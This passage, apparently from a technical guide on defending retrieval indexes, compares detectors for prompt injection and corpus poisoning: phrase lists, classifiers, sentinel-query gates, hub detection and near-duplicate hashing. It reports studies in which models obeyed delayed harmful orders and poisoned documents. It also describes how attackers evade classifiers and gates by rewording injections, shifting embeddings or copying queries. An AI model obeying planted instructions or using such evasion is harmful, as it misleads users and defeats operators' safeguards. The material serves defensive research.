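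The published counts imply that the phrase list matched about 10,700 innocent pages, a false-positive rate of only one page in 112,000. But real injections were about as rare, with confirmed cases on 9,676 pages, so more than half of the matches were innocent. The share of false alarms was higher by site. Only 285 of the 999 Common Crawl hosts with a match had a confirmed injection, so an operator who blocked every matching site would have blocked 714 needlessly. An index of security news or programming manuals would surely produce far more false alarms per document than the web as a whole.

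Many of the confirmed injections had purposes other than planting false answers. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Only about 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. One site used a template on 540 pages instructing AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to cite it. In the Common Crawl material, site operators had placed 81% of the injections, while 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, spread over 81 hosts.

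About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as code comments, metadata and HTTP headers. Many of the others used styling to hide the text. Hiding an order from people is good evidence that it is meant for a machine. But the usual ingestion software strips layout before it stores the text. If it also discards headers and comments, most of these injections never reach the index. If it keeps hidden text but discards the styling that hid it, the order enters the index without the evidence that it was hidden. The check should therefore run on the original page as well as on the extracted text.

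Layout also affected whether the injections worked. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and Acharya asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, which is what many indexes store. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

The recall of a phrase list can't be calculated from the study, because nobody counted the injections that used other words. The finding that 54 templates account for 95% of cases also calls for caution, since a search for stock phrases finds text built from them. Anyone who can read the list can avoid its phrases, but checking for them at ingestion is an easy way to protect against copied attacks.

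### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn from examples instead of relying on a fixed list. PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small language model trained to estimate the probability that a text is an attack. DataSentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret word, adds the document, and checks whether the word appears in the output. If an order in the document has diverted the model, the word is missing. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be especially easy to divert, so that it reacts to orders that a normal model might not follow.

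The paper on CleanBase, a method for finding groups of similar documents, tested both detectors on six document collections. On average, PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of the clean documents and DataSentinel flagged 0.4%. At those rates, an index of a million clean documents would produce 279,000 false alarms with PromptGuard and 4,000 with DataSentinel. Only DataSentinel's rate is low enough for manual review, which would still take a team some weeks.

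DataSentinel can flag a document only if it diverts the model during the test, so it cannot catch a false statement. It would probably also miss an order that takes effect only under some later condition. PromptGuard's catches are hard to interpret, because a program that flagged documents at random at the same rate would also catch 27.9% of the poison. Its flags are informative only if its recall is well above that figure.

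Delayed orders are a practical threat. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that tell an AI agent to act only after a later event, such as the user saying thanks. They tested seven models on 896 matched pairs, each with the same harmful goal in an immediate and a delayed form. On average, the models carried out the harmful action in 2.4% of immediate cases and 16.5% of delayed ones. xAI's Grok-4.20 obeyed none of the immediate orders but 34.2% of the delayed ones.

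A delayed order is still an imperative. In "When the bell rings, close the door", the root verb "close" has no subject, so a parser can count the order. Trained classifiers had more trouble. Szczepaniak and colleagues set each one to flag about 1% of clean documents. At that setting, Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's classifier, caught 52.7% of the delayed orders, PIGuard caught 40.5% and PIShield caught 13.4%. Setting the thresholds low enough to catch every delayed order would have flagged 46%, 92% and 97% of the clean documents, respectively.

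Retraining on examples of delayed orders raised recall to between 88% and 99% at the same false-positive rate. The original classifiers had mostly failed because they had never seen this form of attack. But the new training and test examples came from the same generator, so the improvement shows that a classifier can learn a known family of attacks, and is weaker evidence that it can detect a new one.

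The ranking of detectors also changes with the type of text. PIShield was the weakest of the three released classifiers on the test documents, most of which were short, but the best on the output of an agent's tools, which was longer and full of structured data. On the tool output, it cut the success rate of delayed orders from 34.3% to 9.7%, while PIGuard cut it only to 31.7%. Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that no type of detector came first in all their settings. A published score on chatbot prompts is therefore poor evidence of how a classifier will perform on an index of manuals or web pages.

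### Learning the subject instead of the injection

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examines why classifiers miss orders inside documents. Biswas tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. He set each threshold to flag 1% of clean prompts in a standard collection, then kept it fixed for other kinds of text, including emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. Some instructions inserted scams or misinformation. Others told the model to do something odd but not harmful in itself, such as answering in code or another language.

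All three classifiers let through the odd instructions with high confidence. To find out why, Biswas separately varied whether the instruction used harmful wording and whether it stood alone or inside an ordinary document. Harmful wording raised the scores. Putting an instruction inside a document, which is what makes it an injection, lowered the score or left it unchanged. The classifiers had learned to recognise dangerous subject matter more than orders given to a model.

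This is a serious fault for an index, because the check can miss a calm instruction to recommend a certain hotel and can flag a bank's page about common scams for its alarming language. It also gives attackers an obvious way round the check. Biswas used a language model to rewrite injections as innocuous prose, without access to the classifiers' internals, and the classifiers' miss rate rose close to 100%. Some of the rewritten attacks still worked.

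Having a person review documents that score between 40% and 60% would also not catch the missed attacks. Across all the shifts in the kind of text, the attacks that a classifier missed received an average attack probability of 1% or less. A common measure of whether scores match real probabilities can hide this problem. For Prompt Guard 2 on harmful instructions in documents, this measure gave an average error of 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 over the attacks alone, because the test mixed 60 attacks with 778 clean documents.

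Harmless test instructions distort results in another way. BIPIA, the benchmark Biswas used, includes planted instructions such as recommending a book or summarising a report. Biswas left these out on the grounds that a guard is arguably right to give them low scores. Counting them as attacks makes a classifier that ignores harmless requests appear to have poor recall, while leaving them out makes its recall look better. Neither choice is right for every operator, because in a retrieval index an instruction to recommend a particular book may be what the attacker was paid to plant. Operators need to know which instructions a test treated as attacks before they can use its recall figure.

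Repeated examples can inflate scores too. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that all the immediate orders in their test set appeared in the training data, whole or as part of another text. They withheld the retrained classifiers' detection scores for those orders because the scores would have measured memorization.

### Tests for over-defence

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. NotInject, a standard test for it, consists of 339 harmless prompts that include such words. Akinrele and Gowda give "ignore" and "system" as examples. A classifier that has learned the words without the context will flag "Can I ignore this system warning?", and the share of NotInject prompts it flags measures how often it makes this kind of mistake. Akinrele and Gowda found that a simple detector based on word frequencies was surprisingly competitive with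 larger neural models on difficult harmless examples.

NotInject tests one cause of false alarms, in short prompts. It does not show how a check treats a 40-page manual, and the documents most at risk in an index differ in what sets off the alarm:

| Innocent text | What may set off a check |
|---|---|
| Recipes and manuals | Most sentences are orders to the reader |
| Safety notices | Urgent orders, often with "do not" and "ignore" |
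| Code documentation | Orders combined with words such as "system", "override" and "prompt" |
| Articles about prompt injection | Exact quotations of attacks |
| Instruction files for AI agents | Genuine orders to an AI system |

As with word counts, operators can measure the false alarm rate for each document type on documents they already trust. If 300 of these documents of one type produce no false alarms, the true rate for that type is probably below 1%.

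Articles about prompt injection are the hardest to separate from poisoned documents, because the orders they quote are real. Quotation marks and a surrounding explanation help a human reader tell them apart, and Khodayari and Acharya's reviewers relied on such context. An attacker can imitate it by presenting an order as an example. Ingestion software may also split a quotation from the paragraph that introduces it, so that the language model receives the order without the explanation.

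### How errors add up over many windows

Classifiers can often read only a limited amount of text at once. Biswas cut every input to 512 tokens (words or word fragments), roughly 400 words of English. An operator who does this with long documents never checks the later pages. Splitting the text into windows and scoring each one covers the whole document and makes a short instruction easier to detect among clean sentences. The document then usually gets the score of its most suspicious window.

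Suppose a check wrongly flags a clean window with probability p, and a document has N windows. Each window passes with probability 1 − p. If the windows behave independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of flagging the clean document is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Szczepaniak and colleagues give the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If p, the chance of wrongly flagging a window, is 1%, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one window in a harmless document of this length is 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%.

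To keep the false-positive rate for documents at a chosen level α, each window must meet a stricter standard:

$$p=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

For a 1% rate over 402 windows, p must be about 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 clean windows. Dividing α by N gives nearly the same result and is easier to remember.

The formula assumes that windows are independent, but neighbouring windows overlap. Szczepaniak and colleagues used windows of 15 words and moved forward 5 words at a time, so each window shares 10 words with the next. The false-positive rates of their detector, DeFuse, were still close to the formula's predictions. The table compares the rates measured at a fixed threshold with those the formula gives for p = 2%, a value chosen here to fit the measurements.

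| Words in clean document | Windows | Implied by p = 2% | Measured |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 18 | 30.5% | 30.6% |
| 250 | 48 | 62.1% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 98 | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The fixed threshold, rather than the underlying scores, caused the false alarms. With a separate threshold for each length, strict enough to flag none of the 500 clean documents, DeFuse still caught at least 95% of the delayed orders.

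The same thing happened when the researchers moved between collections. They chose a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean Enron emails and applied it to other collections, where it flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of US government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. Document length explained most of the difference. When they cut every document to 100 words and set the threshold again on emails, the rate stayed between 3.6% and 8.5% on all five collections.

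Correcting the threshold means estimating the rate of an event that occurs once in 40,000 windows. This takes a lot of clean text, since even a million windows would contain only about 25 false alarms. The scores must also be fine enough to separate the highest-scoring documents. In one test of DeFuse on the output of an agent's tools, 4.5% of harmless texts scored at least 0.9999, so no threshold could achieve a 1% false-positive rate. The nearest usable threshold flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and left the attack success rate at 25.8%, compared with 34.3% without a defence. Allowing a 5% false-positive rate reduced attack success to 3.0%.

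An index already stores documents in pieces, which partly solves this problem. The operator can quarantine one piece of a manual and leave the rest available. Each piece also has fewer windows than the whole document, but a 300-word piece still has 58, and a 1% error rate per window would flag 44% of clean pieces. Operators should therefore set thresholds using pieces of the size they store.

DeFuse takes about a millisecond per document on a laptop, so processing time is no obstacle. It is weaker on unfamiliar wording, with a recall of 88% at a false-positive rate of 4.7% on phrases and patterns absent from its training data. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who rewrites the order to avoid detection.

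### False statements contain no orders

The sentence "The company moved its headquarters to Lyon in March" has an instruction density of zero whether it is true or false. It contains no phrase from an attack list and addresses nobody. DataSentinel's model can still repeat the secret word after reading it. Even a perfect classifier of orders would correctly pass the sentence, because it contains none. If the sentence is false, it does its damage later, when someone asks where the company is based and the answering model treats the document as evidence.

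An attacker who can't use instructions may therefore lose little. Zou and colleagues found that false facts worked better than instructions, though Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on Natural Questions. Even a perfect check for instructions would force only some attackers to use a weaker method.

Some statements influence a model without commanding it. The web template that told AI systems to cite one page also described that page as the authoritative source on its subject. Without the order, that description is a boast like those on many honest websites. *ToxicRAG*'s invented authorities also give the model a reason to prefer the false claim. Detecting such a document requires evidence beyond its wording, such as which queries it would answer, where it came from and what other documents say.

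## Testing which queries a new document would answer

An operator can check which sentinel queries would retrieve a new document by comparing the document's embedding with those of the queries. The operator encodes the queries once, then runs the comparison on every new document. It can pick out even a false statement in ordinary prose.

A document's rank for a sentinel depends on its competitors as well as its own similarity to the sentinel. A cosine similarity of 0.70 may put a document first for a question the index barely covers and fortieth for one it covers well. The operator therefore stores an entry similarity with each sentinel, which is the similarity of the document currently last in its top-k. A new document with a higher similarity would enter the top-k.

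### The sentinel-query gate

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, turned this comparison into an admission check. For M sentinels q₁ to q_M with entry similarities τ₁ to τ_M, a document with embedding d gets the score

$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos(d,q_j)>\tau_j\right]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the document would enter that sentinel's top-k and 0 otherwise, so h(d) is the share of sentinels whose top-k the document would enter. The gate quarantines a document if its score is at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores documents known to be clean and picks the value that about 1% of them meet or exceed.

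Suppose an airline keeps ten sentinel queries for its help pages and passes the top three documents for each query to the model. Three new documents arrive: a genuine page on baggage, a page built to rank for as many questions as possible, and a page giving a false support number. The similarities are invented, and a tick marks each one high enough to put the document in the top three.

| Sentinel query | Entry similarity | Baggage page | Broad page | False number |
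|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| How do I change my flight? | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 ✓ | 0.49 |
| What is the baggage allowance? | 0.78 | 0.86 ✓ | 0.80 ✓ | 0.41 |
| How do I get a refund? | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.78 ✓ | 0.58 |
| Can I choose my seat? | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.77 ✓ | 0.40 |
| Can I bring a pet? | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 ✓ | 0.38 |
| How do I join the loyalty scheme? | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.76 ✓ | 0.47 |
| When does check-in open? | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
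| Do I need a visa? | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.72 ✓ | 0.39 |
| How do I report lost luggage? | 0.75 | 0.79 ✓ | 0.78 ✓ | 0.55 |
| What number do I call for help? | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.88 ✓ |
| Score h(d) | | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If about 1% of the airline's trusted pages reach four or more sentinels, the threshold is 0.4. The gate then quarantines the broad page and admits the other two, including the page with the false number, which has the lowest score of the three.

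Admitting a document raises the entry similarity of each sentinel it reaches, so the software must update those values. Pathak and Sharma's version stores the 50 highest similarities for each sentinel, so it usually doesn't need to run a new search, even after a deletion. In an index of 100,000 documents, scoring a document and updating the sentinels took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to ingest it, or about 3%. Encoding the text took most of the rest.

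### Why the gate catches hubs

The broad page in the example is a hub, a document that a system retrieves for a great many queries. Hubs also occur without an attacker. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies how a few points in high-dimensional data become near neighbours of an unusually large number of others. Embeddings are high-dimensional, often with several hundred numbers per text.

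An attacker can deliberately make a hub by placing a document's embedding close to many queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier image search experiment in which an attacker used 100 queries to build one hub. The system ranked that hub first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

A hub is easy to find because it is retrieved for so many queries. A document that enters the top-k for a fifth of all queries will enter it for about a fifth of any representative sample, even if the attacker has never seen the sample. In Pathak and Sharma's test, none of the attacker's queries were among the sentinels.

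Their main collection held 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and biomedicine. They used 5,571 sentinels: half the collection's real queries, plus the centres of 500 groups of similar documents. With k set to 10, the sentinels retrieve 55,710 results in total, so each document appears 0.56 times on average. A threshold of 0.0007, or about four sentinels, flagged 1% of 5,000 random documents.

At that threshold the gate caught every hub built for queries in general. It also caught every hub built for a single topic at the attack setting the researchers had chosen in advance. But these hubs were only embeddings, with no text behind them. When the researchers produced text with nearly the same embeddings, the gate's recall averaged 91% over five runs and ranged from 79% to 100%. The text was garbled, so a perplexity filter would probably have caught much of what the gate missed.

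An attacker can also make a topic hub harder for the gate to detect, but fewer queries then retrieve it. At the main setting, 59% of the topic's queries and 6.6% of all queries retrieved the hub. When Pathak and Sharma further suppressed its reach beyond the topic, the gate's recall fell to 36%, but only 7% of the topic's queries still retrieved the hub. They count a hub as effective only if it reaches at least 20% of its topic's queries, though an attacker who cares about only a few questions might accept 7%.

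The two research groups disagree about whether to score each topic separately. Pathak and Sharma tried this with five encoders and found no reliable benefit, while Habler and colleagues found all ten of their topic hubs by scanning one topic at a time after a general scan had found none. The difference probably comes from how they chose documents for review. The general scan selected a fixed number of top-scoring items, and broader hubs filled every place, whereas a threshold doesn't limit how many documents can be selected. Even so, Pathak and Sharma found that a topic hub could evade both general and per-topic scoring on a narrow COVID-19 collection with only 50 queries.

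### Innocent hubs

Glossaries and overviews might seem likely to trip the gate, since they touch on many subjects. Pathak and Sharma found that they did so no more often than random documents:

| Innocent documents | Number tested | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
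| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 862 | 86% |

The natural hubs were the 1% of documents that the collection's queries retrieved most often. On a second collection of general web text, the gate flagged 94% of these hubs. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a large share of the false alarms falls on the documents that users see most.

Pathak and Sharma conclude that the score cannot separate natural hubs from malicious ones, and that the operator needs evidence of a document's origin. But their figures suggest that a higher threshold would solve part of the problem. Ninety-nine per cent of the natural hubs reached no more than about 16 sentinels, while a topic hub at the main setting reached the equivalent of about 370. A threshold of 20 would have flagged almost none of the natural hubs and still caught the broadest attacks, though it would have missed more of the weaker ones.

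An audit by Habler and colleagues also supports this. They scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs and examined the highest-scoring 0.1%. All of these scored below 10 on the detector's scale, compared with 13 to 17 for hubs planted in other collections.

### Documents aimed at one question

A document written for one question needs to reach the top k only for that question. If the threshold is four sentinels, the gate will pass it unless the question has several sentinels close by. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a document with exactly the same embedding as the target query, which puts it first in the results. The gate admitted the document for 50.6% of the 10,200 queries in the original collection and for 89.9% on general web text. The paper also proves that gates of this kind cannot stop coordinated documents that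 resemble an ordinary upload.

The gate admitted the document for 61% of the most unusual queries, those furthest from the bulk of the others, compared with 38% of the most central ones. When it rejected the document, a small shift in the embedding was typically enough to get it admitted, and the shifted version was still almost identical to the query, with a cosine similarity of 0.986.

Adding sentinels on every subject would have limited benefit, because only those on the attacked topic are likely to respond to a poisoned document. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, wrote poisoned texts for particular questions and then tried other questions on a collection of 600 newsgroup posts. The texts reached the top five for 12% to 38% of other questions on the same topic and for none of 40 unrelated ones. A gate that waits for four sentinels to respond may therefore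 still admit the document.

### Watching a short list of sensitive queries

With thousands of sentinels, an operator cannot review every document that reaches a single one. A stricter rule is practical for a short list of sensitive queries where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as questions about support numbers, payment details or drug doses.

If an index holds a million documents and has 20 sensitive sentinels with k set to 5, the sentinels have 100 places in total. A new document that resembles the old ones has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking one of these places, so an operator who adds 1,000 documents a day would review about one every ten days. This estimate is too low when many documents arrive on a sensitive subject, as they might during a product recall.

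Each sensitive subject needs several differently worded sentinels, because the attacker may target a wording that the operator did not write. If each of ten sentinels independently had the 12% to 38% chance of responding that Xu and colleagues measured, at least one would respond 72% to 99% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because similar questions tend to succeed or fail together and a top-five place is easier to reach among 600 posts than among a million.

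The query pattern differential (QPD) measures how far a document's retrievals are concentrated on sensitive queries:

$$\text{QPD}(d)=\frac{\text{retrievals by sensitive queries}}{\text{retrievals by sensitive queries}+\text{retrievals by other queries}}$$

In the airline example, suppose the questions about refunds and the support number are sensitive. The baggage page scores 0 out of 2, the hub scores 1 out of 8, or 0.125, and the page with the false number scores 1 out of 1. QPD therefore gives its highest possible score to the document that the gate rated least suspicious.

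QPD normally needs logs of what users asked and what the system retrieved. A new document does not yet appear in those logs, so the operator can instead run a set of test queries and record which ones would retrieve it. *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning* (Thornton, 2025), a code repository with a QPD detector, gives an example with 100 ordinary queries sampled from logs and 20 prepared sensitive ones.

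A simple count distorts the score when the query groups differ in size. With 20 sensitive and 100 ordinary queries, a document that every query retrieves would score 0.17. Dividing each count by the number of queries in its group changes the score to 0.5 and keeps scores comparable when the operator later adds queries to one group.

### The Semantic Chameleon study

The most detailed test of QPD is in *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), which compared two collections. One held 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum for computer security. The other held 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a dataset for fact-checking research.

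The attacks used pairs of documents on bypassing a login system, extracting data or overriding a model's instructions. One document in each pair was mostly ordinary text that linked the subject to the attack, and the other carried the payload. Thornton required the system to retrieve both documents for the target query and to retrieve them for fewer than 30% of ordinary queries. With k set to 10, one of the nine attacks on the forum met both conditions, and none of the nine on Wikipedia did.

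The failures differed between the forum and Wikipedia. On the forum, the system retrieved both documents in only four of the nine attempts, because many genuine posts competed with them. On Wikipedia, it retrieved both every time, but also retrieved them for too many ordinary queries. Another 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles gave the same result.

#### What the detectors found

Thornton tested four detectors:

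- Semantic drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a document's embedding and the average embedding of the collection.
- Keyword anomaly is the average rarity of a document's words, calculated from the same kind of weight that BM25 gives to rare words.
- QPD compares retrievals by sensitive and ordinary queries.
- Clustering looks for documents that the system retrieves together unusually often.

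The first two need only the document and the collection, so they can run at ingestion without changes. The table gives each detector's best F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are poisoned) and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---:|---:|
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Keyword anomaly | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Semantic drift | 0.182 | 0.014 |
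| Clustering | 0.182 | 0.003 |

All four did much worse on the forum. The reason is easiest to see for rare words. A common rarity weight is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. Suppose "exfiltration", the removal of data without permission, appears in 10 of the Wikipedia articles and 2,000 of the forum posts. Its weight is then 9.2 on Wikipedia but 3.5 on the forum. A poisoned document full of such words stands out among Wikipedia articles but not among forum posts, which often discuss attacks.

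The same applies to semantic drift, since the average forum post is already about security. QPD did best, but it too lost most of its accuracy, probably because the forum has many legitimate answers that only sensitive queries retrieve. A detector that works well on encyclopedia text may therefore fail on the technical collection an operator most wants to protect.

The F1 scores are probably flattering. The Zenodo record for *Semantic Chameleon* describes QPD's scores as obtained "under optimistic thresholding", which suggests that the thresholds suited the test data better than an operator could expect. Thornton also gives results at fixed false-positive rates:

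| Detector | Collection | False-positive rate | Recall | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QPD | Wikipedia | 0.01% | 66.7% | 9.7 |
| QPD | Security forum | 0.01% | 16.7% | 6.8 |
| Keyword anomaly | Wikipedia | 0.1% | 100% | 97 |
| Keyword anomaly | Security forum | 0.1% | 66.7% | 68 |

The alerts-per-day figure is the size of the collection multiplied by the false-positive rate. For QPD on the forum, 0.01% of 67,941 gives 6.8 false alarms from one scan of the whole collection. This is a daily figure only if the operator rescans everything each day. A check at ingestion examines only new arrivals, so with 5,000 a day, the same rate would produce one false alarm every two days.

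The recall figures are based on very few poisoned documents. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit a test with as few as six poisoned documents, and nine pairs would supply only 18. If there were 18, a recall of 16.7% means three were caught, and the true rate could be from about 4% to 41%. The keyword results for the forum also conflict with each other. Catching two thirds of the poisoned documents with 68 false alarms implies an F1 score of about 0.10 if there were six, or 0.24 if there were 18, far above the 0.010 reported as the best. The ordering of the collections is believable because the vocabulary explains it, but the individual percentages are too unreliable to use for planning.

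#### Whether the attacks changed answers

Thornton also gave five language models the document pairs along with genuine documents. Across 15 scenarios, the share of answers containing usable attack instructions ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. Without the payload document, no model produced such instructions.

In a smaller trial on 156,777 documents from a network security company, attacks prepared for another collection were never retrieved, but attacks prepared with the company's own encoder ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Which queries a document ranks for depends on the encoder and the competing documents, so an operator has to run sentinel queries on the live system rather than rely on results from another.

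### Hybrid retrieval changes the test

The study's best result came from changing the retrieval method. Thornton tested 50 attacks on the forum whose text a program had adjusted to move its embedding towards the target query. With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 38% of cases. Thornton then blended the embedding score v with the BM25 score b, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1:

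$$\text{score}=\alpha v+(1-\alpha)b$$

None of the 50 attacks got both documents into the top five when α was set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The adjusted text was close to the query in meaning but lacked many of the query's words, so BM25 ranked it low.

An attacker who optimised for both scores did much better, getting both documents retrieved in all 25 attempts at every setting of α. Thornton reports success rates of only 20% to 44% because the other attempts broke the rule about ordinary queries. An attacker who does not mind appearing in extra results would have succeeded every time at the retrieval stage. However, this test used a sample of 2,000 forum posts, which offered less competition than the full collection.

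An attacker can defeat hybrid retrieval by copying the question into a document, without any optimisation. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added five such documents per question to two scientific collections. At least one reached the hybrid top ten for every question on SciFact and 91% of those on NFCorpus. With one document per question, the figures were 100% and 89%. Their hybrid combined BM25 with an older method of comparing meaning, but a modern encoder used alone was just as vulnerable.

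Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that contained nearly all of a query's words, giving rare words more weight. They ran this rule after retrieval, but an operator could apply it to sentinels at ingestion. It removed the copied questions from both collections. With no poison present, it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries average only 2.5 searchable words, and a good document on the subject will often contain them all.

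The sentinel gate must therefore use the same ranking as the live system. If users get hybrid results but the gate compares only embeddings, it will count search positions that a document would never reach and miss some that it would.

### When the best page looks like a plant

The airline's genuine contact page would be retrieved for the sentinel query about the support number and perhaps for no other. Its QPD would then be 1, the same as the false page's. A hospital's only page on overdoses of a rare drug and a company's page on how to report harassment follow the same pattern. Each is written to answer one sensitive question, as is a document planted to give a false answer.

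The first page on a new subject can also cause a false positive. Until it arrives, nothing in the index answers questions about that subject well, so those questions have low entry similarities. One good page can then enter the top-k for every sentinel on the subject at once, and may trigger both the gate and the sensitive-query check. Neither Thornton nor Pathak and Sharma measured false positives for pages of these kinds.

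An operator can estimate how often legitimate pages are flagged by removing the authoritative pages from a copy of the index and resubmitting them as new. Many will probably be flagged. Listing the sentinel queries that retrieved a page can at least shorten the review, because they show which claim to check. An airline employee can confirm a phone number in a minute, but a pharmacist has to check the overdose page.

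## Near-copies: comparing the wording of documents

Checking a single document cannot always distinguish an airline's real contact page from a false one. But if an attacker posts the false page hundreds of times, the copies are evidence. Software can compare the wording of each new document with that of the documents already in the index, then count how many similar ones arrived together.

### Identical files

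A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, two different files practically never do. The operator stores the hash of every document and looks up the hash of each new document among them. The lookup takes a single step however large the index is.

Changing one character in a document produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes misses near-copies. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997) recovered some of these matches by also hashing each page after removing its formatting and capitalization. This doesn't help if the words differ.

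Zou and colleagues tested *PoisonedRAG* against a filter that removed every text whose SHA-256 hash matched another's. The attack's success rate did not change on any of the three collections, because GPT-4 had written each payload separately.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

To find copies that are close but not identical, software can break each text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words. Take these two sentences:

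- Call the airline on this number to change your flight
- Call the airline on this number to cancel your flight

Each has ten words and therefore eight shingles of three words. The first five, from "call the airline" to "this number to", are the same in both. The last three differ because they contain "change" or "cancel". Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts together:

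$$J(A,B)=\frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

Here S(A) is the set of shingles in text A. The sentences share 5 of 11 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.45.

With one-word shingles, the similarity would be 9 out of 11, or 0.82, but word order would not count, so a scrambled copy would score 1. Longer shingles preserve order but exaggerate small edits, since one changed word alters every shingle that contains it. This effect is smaller in longer texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word page leaves a similarity of 0.98 with three-word shingles.

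Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* also defines containment, the share of document A's shingles that occur in document B. Containment finds text that someone has pasted into a longer page. If a 100-word paragraph appears inside a 2,000-word article, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.05, but the containment of the paragraph in the article is 1.

Neither measure would be very effective against *PoisonedRAG*. If two of its texts share a nine-word question and follow it with 30 words each of different prose, they have 7 shingles in common out of 67, a similarity of 0.10. The actual similarity may be a little higher because both texts state the same false fact, but it would still be far below any sensible threshold for near-copies.

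### MinHash and banding

Storing and comparing full sets of shingles takes a lot of memory and computation, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle a random-looking number, the same one wherever the shingle occurs, and the software keeps only the smallest number in each document.

In the example, the two sentences have 11 distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The sentences have the same minimum if that number belongs to one of the five shared shingles, and different minima if it belongs to one of the other six, which each appear in only one sentence. The chance that the minima agree is therefore 5 in 11, which is the Jaccard similarity. The same argument works for any two sets.

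Comparing a single minimum gives only a yes or a no, so the software repeats the process with, say, 100 hash functions. The share of minima that agree estimates the similarity, with a standard error of at most 0.05. Broder considered 100 values a reasonable sample and 200 more than enough. Samples of that size take 300 to 800 bytes per document.

Comparing every signature with every other is still slow. A million documents form half a trillion pairs, and the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* estimates that a laptop would need almost six days to compare them at a microsecond each. Banding avoids most of that work. The software divides each signature into b bands of r minima and compares two documents only if they agree on every minimum in at least one band. For documents with similarity s, one band matches with probability s^r, so the chance that at least one does is

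$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of 5, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.96% chance of being compared. The chance falls to about 32% for the two example sentences, whose similarity is 0.45, and to 4.7% at a similarity of 0.3. Finding a new document's likely near-copies takes only 20 lookups, one per band. An attacker who rewords each copy until the similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.3 will usually escape comparison, and the few pairs that are compared will probably fall below the threshold.

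### SimHash

SimHash reduces a document to a fingerprint, often 64 bits long. It hashes each word to 64 bits and keeps 64 running totals, one for each bit position. It adds the word's weight to a total if the word's bit in that position is 1 and subtracts the weight if the bit is 0. The fingerprint has a 1 for each positive total and a 0 for the rest. A small edit shifts the totals slightly and flips only bits whose totals were near zero, so the fingerprints of near-copies differ in only a few bits.

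The method comes from Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*. If θ is the angle between two lists of word weights, each bit agrees with probability

$$1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

If the word-weight vectors of two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the angle between them is about 8 degrees, and the documents' 64-bit SimHash fingerprints differ in about 3 bits on average.

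Google's engineers chose roughly the same cut-off. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) tested SimHash on 8 billion web pages and counted two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most 3 bits. In a sample of pairs judged by hand, precision and recall were both near 0.75. The sample only included pairs that differed in up to ten bits, so it left out near-copies with more distant fingerprints.

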